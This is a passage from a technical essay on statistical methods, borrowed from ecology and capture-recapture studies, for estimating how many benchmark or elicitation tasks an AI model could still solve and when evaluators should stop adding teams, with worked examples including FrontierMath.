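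The solve matrix alone cannot give the difficulty of an unsolved task. However high the assumed difficulty, a higher one fits a row of zeros better, so any finite estimate comes from prior assumptions. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench hacking challenges that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted a related model to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well.

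Ho and colleagues also describe how a single ability number leaves out specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images. Elicitation teams with different specialities would deviate from predictions in the same way, so the evaluator should check whether a team's unexpected successes are concentrated in one field.

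### Including the rows of zeros

So far, the estimators have used the unsolved tasks only as an upper limit. A site-occupancy model includes them in the calculation. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, developed it for repeated visits to a fixed list of places where a species may or may not live. For tasks, let ψ (psi) be the probability that a listed task is solvable, and let p1 to p5 be the five teams' chances of solving a solvable task. The probability that only the second and fourth teams solve a task is

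ψ × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4 × (1 − p5)

A row of zeros can arise in two ways, so its probability has two parts:

ψ × (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4) × (1 − p5) + (1 − ψ)

The first part covers a solvable task that every team missed, and the second covers an unsolvable task. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities for all the tasks, and the analyst looks for the values of ψ and the p's that maximize it.

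MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to volunteers' records of frogs and toads calling at 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that the toads were present at 49%. For spring peepers, which the volunteers detected more reliably, the figures were 83% and 85%.

With one solve probability for all solvable tasks, the model gives ψ = 0.42 for the five-team example, or 42 solvable tasks, but the true value is 0.60. The equal-probability estimate has the same error, and *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* confirms that ignoring differences in detection makes estimates of presence too low. The fitted model also gives each unsolved task about a 0.5% chance of being solvable, although 18 of the 58 unsolved tasks (31%) are solvable.

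This model improves on the earlier ones by letting covariates affect ψ and p separately. Needing to read an image might make a task less likely to be solvable, while length might only lower a team's chance of solving it. The evaluator has these covariates for every task. The model also handles gaps in the solve matrix, because a team that never tried a task contributes nothing to that task's row. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, leaving out 10% of visits at random increased the standard error by 5%, and leaving out 20% increased it by 11%.

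In the same simulations, the estimates of ψ were reasonably unbiased when each visit had at least a 30% chance of detecting the species with five visits, or at least a 50% chance with two. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when ψ comes out close to 1, the chance of detection is below 15%, and there were fewer than seven visits. Five teams working on tasks with a 10% solve probability would meet the last two conditions.

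Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly argued that occupancy models are hard to fit and that ignoring imperfect detection can be better than adjusting for it. In a reply, Lahoz-Monfort, MacKenzie and colleagues reject that conclusion as poorly founded. For a task list, ignoring imperfect detection would mean treating every unsolved task as unsolvable, which is the mistake that estimating headroom is meant to avoid.

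### Why a known list does not settle the matter

Allowing solve probabilities to vary in the occupancy model brings back the identifiability problem. Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, demonstrated this by fitting several distributions for the chance of detection to data from a bird survey. Observers visited each of 50 stops along a route 11 times and recorded tree swallows at 29 stops, or 58%.

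| Distribution of detection probability | Estimated share of stops occupied | −2 × log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every stop | 0.587 | 223.96 |
| Two levels | 0.665 | 189.11 |
| Bell curve on the log-odds | 0.777 | 189.97 |
| Beta | 0.916 | 190.03 |

The data clearly rule out a constant chance of detection, but the other three models fit almost equally well. One implies that observers missed the swallows at about 4 occupied stops, and another implies about 17.

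Counting the rows of zeros does not help choose between distributions. If one distribution implies more missed sites than another, its estimate of ψ is also higher, and the expected number of rows of zeros stays the same. Royle also found that with 10 or 20 visits instead of 5, at least two models generally still had nearly the same fit but very different values of ψ.

The disagreement was more serious for some species than for others. For catbirds, the estimates from the models with varying detection ranged only from 0.43 to 0.47. An evaluator can therefore fit several distributions and report the range of estimates. A narrow range is reassuring but doesn't prove the estimates are right, since all the fitted distributions might be wrong in the same direction.

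Occupancy models also assume that nobody records a species where it is absent. *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) reports that even a low rate of false detections can severely bias the estimate, and extends the model to allow for them. False solves in a solve matrix are the same kind of error, so the singletons still need checking even when the model includes the zeros.

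### When teams influence one another

Teams' results may also be related for reasons other than difficulty. A shared scaffold or a copied write-up increases their overlap, and a deliberate division of labour reduces it. With three or more teams, an evaluator can estimate some of this dependence with a *log-linear model*, which Stephen Fienberg applied to the problem in 1972.

Suppose that 80 tasks on a list of 100 are solvable and equally difficult. Teams A and C each solve half of the 80, independently of each other. Team B uses A's scaffold and solves 80% of the tasks that A solved and 20% of those that A missed, regardless of whether C solved them. The solvable tasks fall into eight cells according to which teams are expected to solve them, and the evaluator cannot observe the number in the cell for tasks that no team solved.

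| | A and B both solved | Only A of the two | Only B of the two | Neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C solved | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C failed | 16 | 4 | 4 | Unseen |

Together the teams have solved 64 of the 80 solvable tasks, so the unseen cell contains 16. The 20 unsolvable tasks are also unsolved but aren't part of the cell. Each team solved 40 tasks. A and B have 32 solves in common, so the two-team formula gives a total of 50, fewer than the 64 already solved. A and C have 20 in common, which gives the correct total of 80. Chao's formula, applied to all three teams, gives 72.

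The log-linear model writes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum. Let a be 1 if team A solved the task and 0 if it did not, with b and c defined in the same way:

log(count) = u0 + u1·a + u2·b + u3·c + u4·ab + u5·ac + u6·bc + u7·abc

The terms u1 to u3 reflect how many tasks each team solves, and u4 to u6 reflect dependence between pairs of teams. The last term, u7, is the *highest-order interaction*. The equation has eight unknowns and the evaluator has only seven counts, so the evaluator has to assume a value for one unknown. The usual choice is u7 = 0, as *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) explains.

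Setting u7 to zero assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for the tasks C solved as for the tasks C failed. For the tasks C solved, the odds ratio is (16 × 16) / (4 × 4) = 16, so the odds of B solving a task are 16 times as high if A solved it. For the tasks C failed, it is (16 × unseen) / (4 × 4), which equals the unseen count. If the two ratios are equal, the unseen count is 16. The assumption is correct here because the relationship between A and B doesn't depend on C's results.

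The counts cannot confirm it. An odds ratio of 8 among C's failures would give a headroom of 8 tasks and an odds ratio of 32 would give 32, and both fit the seven observed counts perfectly.

Unequal difficulty usually makes the assumption false. In the original five-team example, any three teams leave 22 solvable tasks unsolved on average, but the log-linear model gives an estimate of 8.6. Most of the tasks the third team solved are easy, so the other two teams' results on them are only moderately related, with an odds ratio of 3.1. The tasks it failed are a mixture of a few easy and many hard ones, so the odds ratio there is 7.9. Using 3.1 for those tasks too makes the estimated headroom too small. The resulting total of 46.5 is still closer to the true total than the 40.7 that Chao's formula gives from the same unrounded counts, because the pairwise terms account for part of the effect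 of difficulty.

The number of possible patterns of success grows quickly with the number of teams. Five teams produce 31 observable patterns, and the full model needs at least one task in each. The example has only 42 solved tasks, and everyone solved 10 of them, which leaves 32 tasks for the other 30 patterns. Some patterns will almost certainly have no tasks. Analysts often drop further interactions to get a steadier estimate. Fienberg favoured models with few terms for this reason but warned that too few would bias the result. Analysts can use the data to test whether dropping a lower-order term was a mistake, but they can't test the assumption about u7 this way.

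### Choosing an assumption and varying it

Recent work has focused on stating the untestable assumption openly. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) object to the common practice of fitting many models and choosing among them by fit, because the models may make different assumptions about the unseen cell. They want analysts to choose that assumption first, based on how the lists were produced, and to give no estimate if they cannot justify an assumption.

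Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four organisations' lists contained 4,400 victims between them. Setting the four-way interaction to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues instead assume that the American Bar Association's and Human Rights Watch's lists are independent. The two organisations had interviewed refugees separately across similar areas, and neither had tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. This assumption gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

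An evaluator can reason the same way about teams. In the three-team example, the evaluator would see from the records that A and B used the same scaffold and that C had no contact with either. This is a good reason to assume that A and C are independent, and their overlap gives the correct total of 80. The evaluator could not tell from the counts alone that A and C are a better pair than A and B.

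*Sensitivity analysis* then shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use a number ξ (xi) to describe how far two lists depart from independence. For teams A and C, it is the odds of A solving a task that C failed, divided by the odds of A solving one that C solved. Independence means ξ = 1, and values below 1 mean that the teams tend to solve the same tasks. In Kosovo, lowering ξ from 1 to 0.7 raised the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. For A and C, who have 20 shared solves and 20 each of their own, the solvable total is

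N = 60 + 20 / ξ

The total is 89 when ξ is 0.7 and 100 when ξ is 0.5. The list has only 100 tasks, so the positive dependence between these two teams can't be any stronger than that. Researchers counting war deaths don't have such a limit.

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* makes a weaker assumption, that two teams are independent on the tasks that all the other teams missed. The headroom is the number of tasks that only the first team solved, times the number that only the second solved, divided by the number that both solved and no other team did. For A and C, this gives 4 × 16 / 4 = 16, which is correct. For A and B, it gives 4 × 4 / 16 = 1, which is too low because their shared scaffold makes them dependent even on these tasks.

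The same calculation for two of the five original teams, using unrounded counts, gives 10.8, which is exactly Chao's estimate. The two formulas are the same when teams have equal skill. Chao's lower bound can therefore be read as the estimate an evaluator gets by assuming that two teams succeed independently on the tasks the other teams missed. That estimate is still too low because those tasks vary in difficulty.

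The analyst can also use covariates by making the calculation separately for tasks with different features and combining the results, which amounts to stratification without fixed boundaries. Instead of assuming that the remaining interaction is zero, the analyst can assume that it lies between −δ and δ. In the three-team example, a δ of 0.7 gives a headroom of about 8 to 32. Choosing δ requires a judgement about the teams, which is harder for interactions among several teams than for the dependence between two. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge plausible values once more than three lists are involved.

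### Preventing the problem by design

Royle concluded that low and uneven detection should be addressed when planning a survey rather than afterwards with complicated models. With a typical detection probability of 12% and large differences between sites, models that were hard to tell apart after five visits gave occupancy estimates from 0.51 to 0.91; the true value was 0.75. With a typical probability of 27% and half the spread on the log-odds scale, the estimates ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better with five well-funded teams than with ten that can barely attempt the hard tasks, although a larger budget per team also changes which tasks count as solvable.

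Blind assignment removes one source of dependence between teams. The organiser gives each team the tasks in a separate random order and does not share the other teams' progress, so the teams cannot divide the work among themselves. If no team has time for the whole list, each can receive a random subset, and the occupancy likelihood can account for the tasks a team was not given.

Giving teams different starting methods reduces their shared blind spots, but hand-picking specialists can make the estimate too high. Drawing each team's method at random from a list keeps the teams closer to a random sample of the listed methods. Having at least two teams use the same method also helps. In the three-team example, the organiser could measure how much the common scaffold mattered by comparing the 32 solves that A and B shared with the 20 that A and C shared.

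MacKenzie and colleagues suggest visiting only some sites repeatedly and using the resulting detection rate for sites visited once. Similarly, evaluators could concentrate extra effort on a random sample of the unsolved tasks. Suppose 20 more teams tried 15 of the 58 unsolved tasks in the five-team example. On average they would solve about 4, which scales up to a headroom of about 15, compared with the true 18. This would take 300 attempts, with each team trying each sampled task once, fewer than the 500 in the original exercise. The estimate would still be too low on average, but the only sources of error would be solvable tasks that all 20 extra teams missed and the small sample size.

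A more direct check is to plant tasks known to be solvable. The organisers of AIxCC, a US government competition for automated security tools, did this with software vulnerabilities. The teams must not be able to recognise the planted tasks. If they solve 14 of 20 planted tasks and 42 of the others, they have apparently found 70% of what is solvable, so the estimated number of solvable tasks among the others is 42 / 0.7 = 60. The teams do not need to be independent, and could even have copied from one another, because the calculation uses only what they solved together.

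However, planted tasks have to be as difficult as the other solvable ones. If the organiser found them by acting as a sixth team of the same kind, they would be about 24 easy tasks and 3 hard ones. The five teams would solve 93% of them, and the estimate would be only 45. To avoid this, the organiser can make many more attempts than the teams are allowed and keep some tasks that the model rarely solves. A task that it solves in 10 of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of being solved in 10 attempts, which matches the hard tasks in the example. The organiser can then compare the teams' success on planted and other tasks within each band of difficulty.

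The number of planted tasks limits the precision of the estimate. With 14 of 20 solved, the 95% interval for the share found runs from 48% to 85%, which puts the solvable total between 49 and 87. With 42 of 60 solved, the total would lie between 52 and 73. But planting 60 tasks would double the number of solvable tasks in the example, and the teams would need time to attempt them all.

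## Predicting what further teams would solve and deciding whether to stop

An evaluator deciding whether to hire another team needs to know only how much of the headroom that team would solve. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" For software, the first question is how many bugs exist, and the second is how many will turn up in a given period. The solve matrix is much better for answering the second question than the first.

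### The next team's yield

After m teams, a task with solve probability p is still unsolved with probability (1 − p)^m. The next team then solves it with probability p. Summing over the solvable tasks gives

expected headroom = sum of (1 − p)^m

expected yield of the next team = sum of p × (1 − p)^m

Because of the extra factor p, nearly impossible tasks can greatly increase the headroom but hardly change the yield. With five teams, tasks with a solve probability of one in six add most to the yield, because the teams have probably already solved the much easier tasks and the next team will probably fail the much harder ones.

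The Good-Turing estimate of the yield is the number of singletons divided by the number of teams, or Q1 / m. In the invented example, the estimate is 10 / 5 = 2.0 new tasks, and the true expected yield is 1.8.

The jackknife uses the same number, the average number of tasks a fifth team adds to those solved by the other four. A sixth team should add slightly fewer.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) recount in *Besting Good—Turing* that Good's 1953 paper grew out of work with Turing on breaking wartime codes. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009) explain Turing's reasoning in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*. Applied to tasks, this reasoning gives each solvable but unsolved task a solve probability of roughly Q1 / (m × headroom). Multiplying by the number of such tasks, which is the unknown headroom, gives an expected yield of roughly Q1 / m.

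The singletons and doubletons also limit how wrong the estimate can be. The yield after five teams cannot exceed the average yield of the fifth, so Q1 / m is an upper bound on the expected yield if we use expected counts. Averaging over the odds of success, as in the proof of Chao's bound, gives a lower bound:

(Q1 / m) × (m − 1) × Q1 / ((m − 1) × Q1 + 2 × Q2)

In the example, the lower bound is 2.0 × 40 / 48 = 1.7, so the yield is between 1.7 and 2.0 for any mixture of difficulties, apart from chance variation in the counts. The headroom has no comparable upper bound.

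Lee and Böhme show that Good-Turing is the first term of an exact series. For five teams, the series is

Q1 / 5 − Q2 / 10 + Q3 / 10 − Q4 / 5 + Q5 − (sum of p^6)

In their setting the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1, so the last term quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows. Even there, the full series is too erratic to use. They use a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations of the counts, which reduces the mean squared error to roughly 80% of Good-Turing's. In a solve matrix, the last term can be large. It is 7.9 tasks in the example, because each team has an 80% chance of solving each easy task. The evaluator cannot observe this term, so it is safer to use the first term alone.

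Good-Turing requires the next team to be the same kind of team as the others. For example, the five teams that each specialise in a different field produce 35 singletons, so a sixth team is estimated to add 7 new tasks. But there is no sixth field, and another specialist in one of the five would add only 1.9 tasks on average.

The method does not require a team's successes on different tasks to be independent. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* treats each day's catch of butterflies as one independent draw, since butterflies of the same species tend to appear together. Each team's list of solved tasks is likewise one independent draw. A scaffold that can open images may solve many image tasks at once, which makes Q1 / m vary more but leaves it right on average.

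### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of the total solve probability that belongs to tasks at least one team has solved. In the example, the solve probabilities of the 60 solvable tasks add up to 27, which is the number of tasks a team solves on average. The unsolved tasks account for 1.8 of that, so coverage is 93%.

The evaluator can estimate coverage as 1 minus the fraction of solves that are singletons. With 10 singletons among 134 solves, this is 1 − 10 / 134, or 92.5%. About 7.5% of the next team's solves should therefore be new, which again comes to two tasks.

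The teams have solved 42 of the 60 solvable tasks, or 70%. Coverage is higher, at 93%, because the remaining 18 tasks are hard and each adds little to the number a team can expect to solve. A report that quotes coverage should explain this difference, because readers will otherwise take coverage to be the share of the model's abilities that the teams have found.

### Predicting several teams ahead

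In 1956 Good and George Toulmin extended the method to larger new samples. Suppose a task is solved λ times on average in the existing sample, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. The chance that the existing teams all miss it is e^(−λ), and the chance that a new group t times as large solves it is 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the product of the two as a series gives terms that match the chances of exactly one solve, two solves and so on. Replacing those chances with the observed counts gives

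new tasks = t × Q1 − t² × Q2 + t³ × Q3 − t⁴ × Q4 + …

Fisher's prediction of 75 new butterfly species is this sum with t = 1, or 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on. For five more teams in the invented example, the series gives 10 − 4 + 6 − 12 + 10 = 10 new tasks, but the true expected number is 7.3. More than two of the ten come from the easy tasks, even though almost none of those remain unsolved. The series overcounts them because it assumes a Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, while each team has an 80% chance of solving an easy task.

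For ten more teams, t is 2 and the series gives 20 − 16 + 48 − 192 + 320 = 180 new tasks, but only 58 tasks on the list remain unsolved. The largest terms come from the tasks that four or five teams have solved, and those tasks provide almost no information about the unsolved ones. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain that the series is nearly unbiased but that its coefficients grow as powers of t. When the sample more than doubles, small chance differences in the counts of tasks solved by several teams overwhelm the prediction.

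Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms does not solve the problem, because the last term kept can dominate. Efron and Thisted instead reduced the later terms gradually. They multiplied the term for i solves by the chance of at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 / (1 + t). With t = 1 and k = 3, the multipliers are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so the prediction for five more teams is 8.75 − 2 + 0.75 = 7.5.

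Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to averaging over many random cut-off points, whose errors tend to alternate in sign and cancel. They also proved that accurate predictions for every possible distribution are feasible only up to a t proportional to log n, where n is the sample size. Under their guarantee, predicting twice as far with the same relative accuracy requires squaring the sample size. This is discouraging for an evaluator with five teams, because the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6.

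The theory also lacks a good prediction interval for solve matrices. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* derives intervals for samples that each contain at most one species, but the distribution of the error is an open problem when each sample can contain several.

### The accumulation curve

Ecologists often plot the number of species found against the number of samples. In the example, this curve rises from an average of 34.2 tasks with two teams to 42 with five. Colwell, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison*, extend this curve beyond the data so that it levels off at an estimate of the total. With Chao's estimate as the ceiling, x further teams are expected to add

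headroom × (1 − (1 − p)^x), where p = 2 × Q2 / ((m − 1) × Q1 + 2 × Q2)

Here p is 8 / 48, or one in six, the solve probability that Chao's estimate implies for the unsolved tasks. Five more teams should therefore add 10 × (1 − (5/6)^5) = 6.0 tasks, compared with a true 7.3. The formula uses too few remaining tasks (10 instead of about 18) and too high a solve probability (one in six instead of one in ten). These errors partly cancel, so the prediction is more accurate than Chao's estimate.

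The cancellation also makes the prediction less sensitive to chance. Chao's headroom is 34 with 13 singletons and 2 doubletons, but 3 with 7 singletons and 6 doubletons, a difference of a factor of about 10. The predictions for five more teams are 10.5 and 2.7, which differ by a factor of about 4.

For predictions much further ahead, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* assumes that rare species follow a power law and predicts

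new tasks = S × ((1 + t)^(Q1 / S) − 1)

The table compares the methods on the invented example, using the rounded counts.

| Further teams | True expected number | Good-Toulmin series | Smoothed series, k from 2 to 5 | Accumulation curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 10 | 6.5 to 7.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 180 | 9.3 to 12.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
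| 20 | 15.6 | 7,528 | 11.8 to 17.6 | 9.7 | 19.6 |

The choice of method hardly matters for one more team. At 20 more, the accumulation curve is close to its ceiling of 10, but the power law never levels off and predicts that about 190 teams would solve all 100 tasks, including the 40 that no team can solve. Colwell and colleagues found that their curves gave reasonable results up to about double or triple the original sample, which here means five to ten more teams. The smoothed series does well in this example, but the evaluator couldn't know that in advance.

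### How many teams would be needed

Chao and colleagues turn the accumulation curve around to ask how many further samples would bring the number found to a chosen share g of the estimated total. Setting the expected new tasks equal to g × N − S and solving for x gives

x = log(1 − (g × N − S) / headroom) / log(1 − p)

In the example, 95% of the estimated 52 tasks is 49.4, or 7.4 more than the teams have solved. The formula gives x = log(0.26) / log(5/6) = 7.4, so the evaluator would need seven or eight more teams.

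That many teams would actually solve only about 52 of the 60 solvable tasks, or about 86%. This would match the estimated total, but about 8 tasks would remain unsolved. Reaching 95% of the true total would take 17 more teams. Chao and colleagues call their result a minimum because it relies on a lower bound for the total.

The formula cannot be used with g = 1, because the curve never reaches its ceiling. Chao and colleagues instead continue sampling until the expected number of singletons falls below one half, because they consider a survey complete once every species has been seen at least twice. In the example, this would take about 30 more teams, and the teams would then have solved 59 of the 60 tasks.

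The last few species usually take a lot of effort to find. Chao and colleagues calculated that seven published surveys would have needed a median of 0.8 times their original effort in additional sampling to find 90% of the estimated species, and 2.2 times to find all of them. A British moth and butterfly survey had observed 240 of an estimated 296 species. Reaching 95% would have required an additional catch about twice the size of the original, and reaching 100% would have required one nearly eleven times the size.

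### Uses in AI research

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* estimates how much a model knows with a method called KnowSum. KnowSum queries the model many times, discards false answers, merges answers that mean the same thing, counts how often each distinct answer appeared, and applies the Efron-Thisted series to those counts.

The paper asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 868 distinct theorems and GPT-4o produced 702, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. GPT-4o also had a larger share of rare answers. A second test counted the medical keywords attached to documents that the models retrieved. DeepSeek-V3 found the most keywords, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest estimated total.

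The paper tested its predictions by hiding part of the data. Predictions for up to three times the observed sample closely matched the hidden answers. But the published totals assume a further sample 100 times as large as the original. With 600,000 requested theorems, log n is only about 13, so a factor of 100 is well outside the range that Orlitsky and colleagues' theorem supports.

The paper uses 100 because the estimates stopped rising at around 80. But the smoothed series always levels off as t grows, however many theorems the model can prove. For k = 3, it approaches 3 × Q1 − 3 × Q2 + Q3. This is the same polynomial extrapolation that Link found in the jackknife, so the plateau is not evidence that the model can prove no more theorems.

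Some of the totals also contradict one another. For Mistral-7B, the paper estimates 1,234 unseen diseases of particular body parts but only 417 unseen diseases of any kind, although the second group includes the first. Rankings that depend on these totals therefore deserve little confidence, unlike the shorter-range predictions.

The estimates in such work depend heavily on how answers are merged. KnowSum has to merge "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" into one item, because otherwise an item that appeared twice becomes two singletons. Suppose five teams search a program for bugs and get the same counts as in the invented example. If two of the four doubletons are recorded under two names each, the counts become 14 singletons and 2 doubletons. Chao's estimate of the headroom then rises from 10 to 39, and the next team's estimated yield rises from 2.0 to 2.8. Merging different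 bugs by mistake has the opposite effect.

For open-ended answers, KnowSum merges two responses if a language model's numerical representations of them are close enough. Varying the closeness threshold over a wide range kept the estimated share of ideas already expressed between 20% and 25% for six of the models. A fixed task list mostly avoids the need to decide which items count as the same, since each task has its own row, although near-duplicate tasks should still share one.

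Two papers from 2026 make more cautious use of the singletons. Spangher and colleagues forecast how much further prompt fragments would improve a model's performance, check the forecasts against later results, and report negligible error up to eight fragments ahead. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard study systems that generate candidate discoveries, verify them and retrain on the accepted ones. They point out that the share of singletons in one batch measures only how varied that batch is, because an item that appears once in the latest batch may be something the system discovered long ago. For the same reason, an evaluator who runs teams in several rounds should count singletons over all the rounds together.

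### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A pass@k curve is an accumulation curve with attempts in place of teams. If a model has made n attempts at every task, and 8 tasks have exactly one success, one more attempt at every task should solve about 8 / n new tasks. (Epoch AI has published repeated runs of this kind.) As with teams, predictions for many more attempts depend on the tasks with a tiny chance of success.

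One common way to extend the curve is a *beta-binomial* fit, which assumes that the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across tasks. If the distribution has parameters a and b, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. For large k, this share falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a), which is a power law. The exponent depends only on how many tasks have a success probability close to zero. With a = 1/2, quadrupling the number of attempts halves the number of unsolved tasks.

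Link's four-session example shows how much to trust such a fit. With attempts in place of teams, four attempts per task have solved 65 tasks. A beta distribution fits the counts exactly as well as a mixture of two difficulty levels. The two distributions predict the following.

| Further attempts per task | New tasks, two difficulty levels | New tasks, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
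| 4 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 20.1 | 31.7 |
| Unlimited | 20.3 | 63 |

The predictions agree for one more attempt and differ by about 10% when the number of attempts doubles. By 20 attempts in total, one is more than 50% larger than the other. A good fit to a pass@k curve is therefore evidence about the next few points, but it becomes less useful the further the analyst extrapolates.

Using a beta distribution also assumes that no task is impossible, so the fitted curve always approaches 100%. It therefore can't be used to decide whether every task is solvable, unless the analyst adds a separate group of tasks that the model can never solve. As in the occupancy models, that group would be difficult to distinguish from very hard tasks using the data.

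Extra attempts with one set-up cannot replace extra teams, because they cannot supply a tool that the set-up lacks. An evaluator should estimate separately how many more tasks extra attempts and extra teams would solve, and spend the next part of the budget on whichever would solve more per hour.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to add another team only if its expected new solves are worth more than the effort required. If each team in the invented example takes 100 hours, the first needs less than 4 hours per solved task. The sixth would solve an estimated 2.0 new tasks, at about 50 hours each, so the evaluator would add it only if a new solve is worth more than 50 hours of work.

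However, one solved task in weapon design may matter more than twenty solved puzzles. To account for this, the evaluator can score each task for seriousness before the teams start, then add up the singletons' scores and divide by the number of teams. This estimates the total seriousness of the next team's new solves, for the same reason that Q1 / m estimates their number. If nine of the ten singletons score 1 and the tenth scores 20, the estimate is 29 / 5 = 5.8. Most of that comes from one task, so the auditors should check it with particular care.

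The rule should use an upper limit for the yield instead of the estimate. Ten singletons are compatible with an expected number of up to about 17 at 95% confidence, so the next team's yield could be as high as 3.4. An evaluator who checks the estimate after every team and stops the first time it is low will tend to stop when the number of singletons happens to be small. Fixing the threshold in advance and applying it to the upper limit reduces this risk. One unproductive team is also weak evidence that few solvable tasks remain. In the example, the sixth team has a 16% chance of solving nothing new, although 18 solvable tasks remain. The chance that both the sixth and the seventh solve nothing new is 3%.

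If no team has solved any of the most serious tasks, the estimated number that another team would solve is zero, but the upper limit is above zero. If tasks are solved independently of one another, seeing no singletons (tasks solved by exactly one team) is compatible with an expected singleton count of up to 3 at 95% confidence. After five teams, that means up to 0.6 new serious tasks per additional team.

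However, the serious tasks may all depend on a single discovery. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none, and shows that useful prediction is impossible without a limit on how many species can appear together. In elicitation, the equivalent discovery could be a prompt or tool that makes a whole class of tasks solvable. If each team has a 45% chance of finding it, five teams will all miss it about 5% of the time. Five unsuccessful teams therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above about 45% per team, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 unsuccessful teams. Because the next team's expected yield is a poor guide to whether such a discovery remains, the evaluator should look for it directly with teams that use new methods.

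False solves make up a larger share of new solves as the yield falls. Avestimehr and colleagues show that, with a fixed rate of verification errors, false discoveries can eventually accumulate faster than true ones because true discoveries become rarer. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of a false solve on each of the 40 unsolvable tasks, which gives an average of 0.4 false solves per team. The sixth team would add 1.8 genuine solves, so most of its new solves would be real. After 17 teams, the genuine yield would be only 0.5, and nearly half of the apparent new solves would be false. Without careful checking, the evaluator might keep paying for teams that mostly produce errors.

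### What a low yield means

The next team's expected yield is the headroom times the average solve probability of the remaining tasks. A yield of 0.5 could therefore come from 5 tasks with a solve probability of 10% or from 500 tasks with a solve probability of 0.1%. In both cases one more team would add little, so the evaluator may have good reason to stop. But if the model is released and 1,000 groups of similar skill try the same tasks, they would solve all 5 tasks in the first case and about 316 in the second.

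A low yield therefore suggests that a few more teams like these, with the same model and budget, would solve few additional tasks. It does not show that the model cannot do the remaining tasks, because the singletons contain little or no information about what many more attempts, larger budgets or untried methods would achieve. For example, later methods solved many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that the program-search teams of 2020 had missed.

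## Applying the estimators to published AI results

Overlapping results are available for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that would typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, normally reports how many problems a model solves in a single run. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) instead counts the problems that any model had ever solved, pooling 127 runs on the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. By October 2025, 165 of these problems had been solved in at least one run.

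The runs fall into six groups. The figures marked "about" come from rounded percentages.

| Group | Runs | Problems solved | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 142 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 134 | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch's benchmarking hub | 52 | about 107 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | about 96 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | about 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | about 84 | 2 |

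There are 25 singletons, and at least two groups solved each of the other 140 problems.

These groups are an imperfect substitute for elicitation teams because they mostly contain different models. Several teams working on GPT-5 would show what GPT-5 can do, whereas the solvable total here is the number of problems that 2025 models could collectively solve in similar set-ups.

The groups also range from one run to 52 and differ in token budget. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times the usual number of tokens, which raised its score on a single run from 25% to 29%. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent itself, and Epoch graded the answers. At least two of the groups include runs of o4-mini. Lucky guesses are unlikely to produce false solves, though, because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

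### GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent

The published counts give the overlap between the two highest-scoring groups, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. All six groups together solved 165 problems, including 13 that neither of these two solved, so the two solved 165 − 13 = 152 between them. Their separate scores add up to 134 + 142 = 276, so they solved 276 − 152 = 124 of the same problems.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 134 × 142 / 124, or about 153 solvable problems, and Chapman's correction barely changes it. The standard error is only 1.3, and the 95% interval runs from 151 to 156. The six groups together had already solved 165 problems, almost nine standard errors above the estimate, even though the estimate suggests that the two groups missed hardly any solvable problems.

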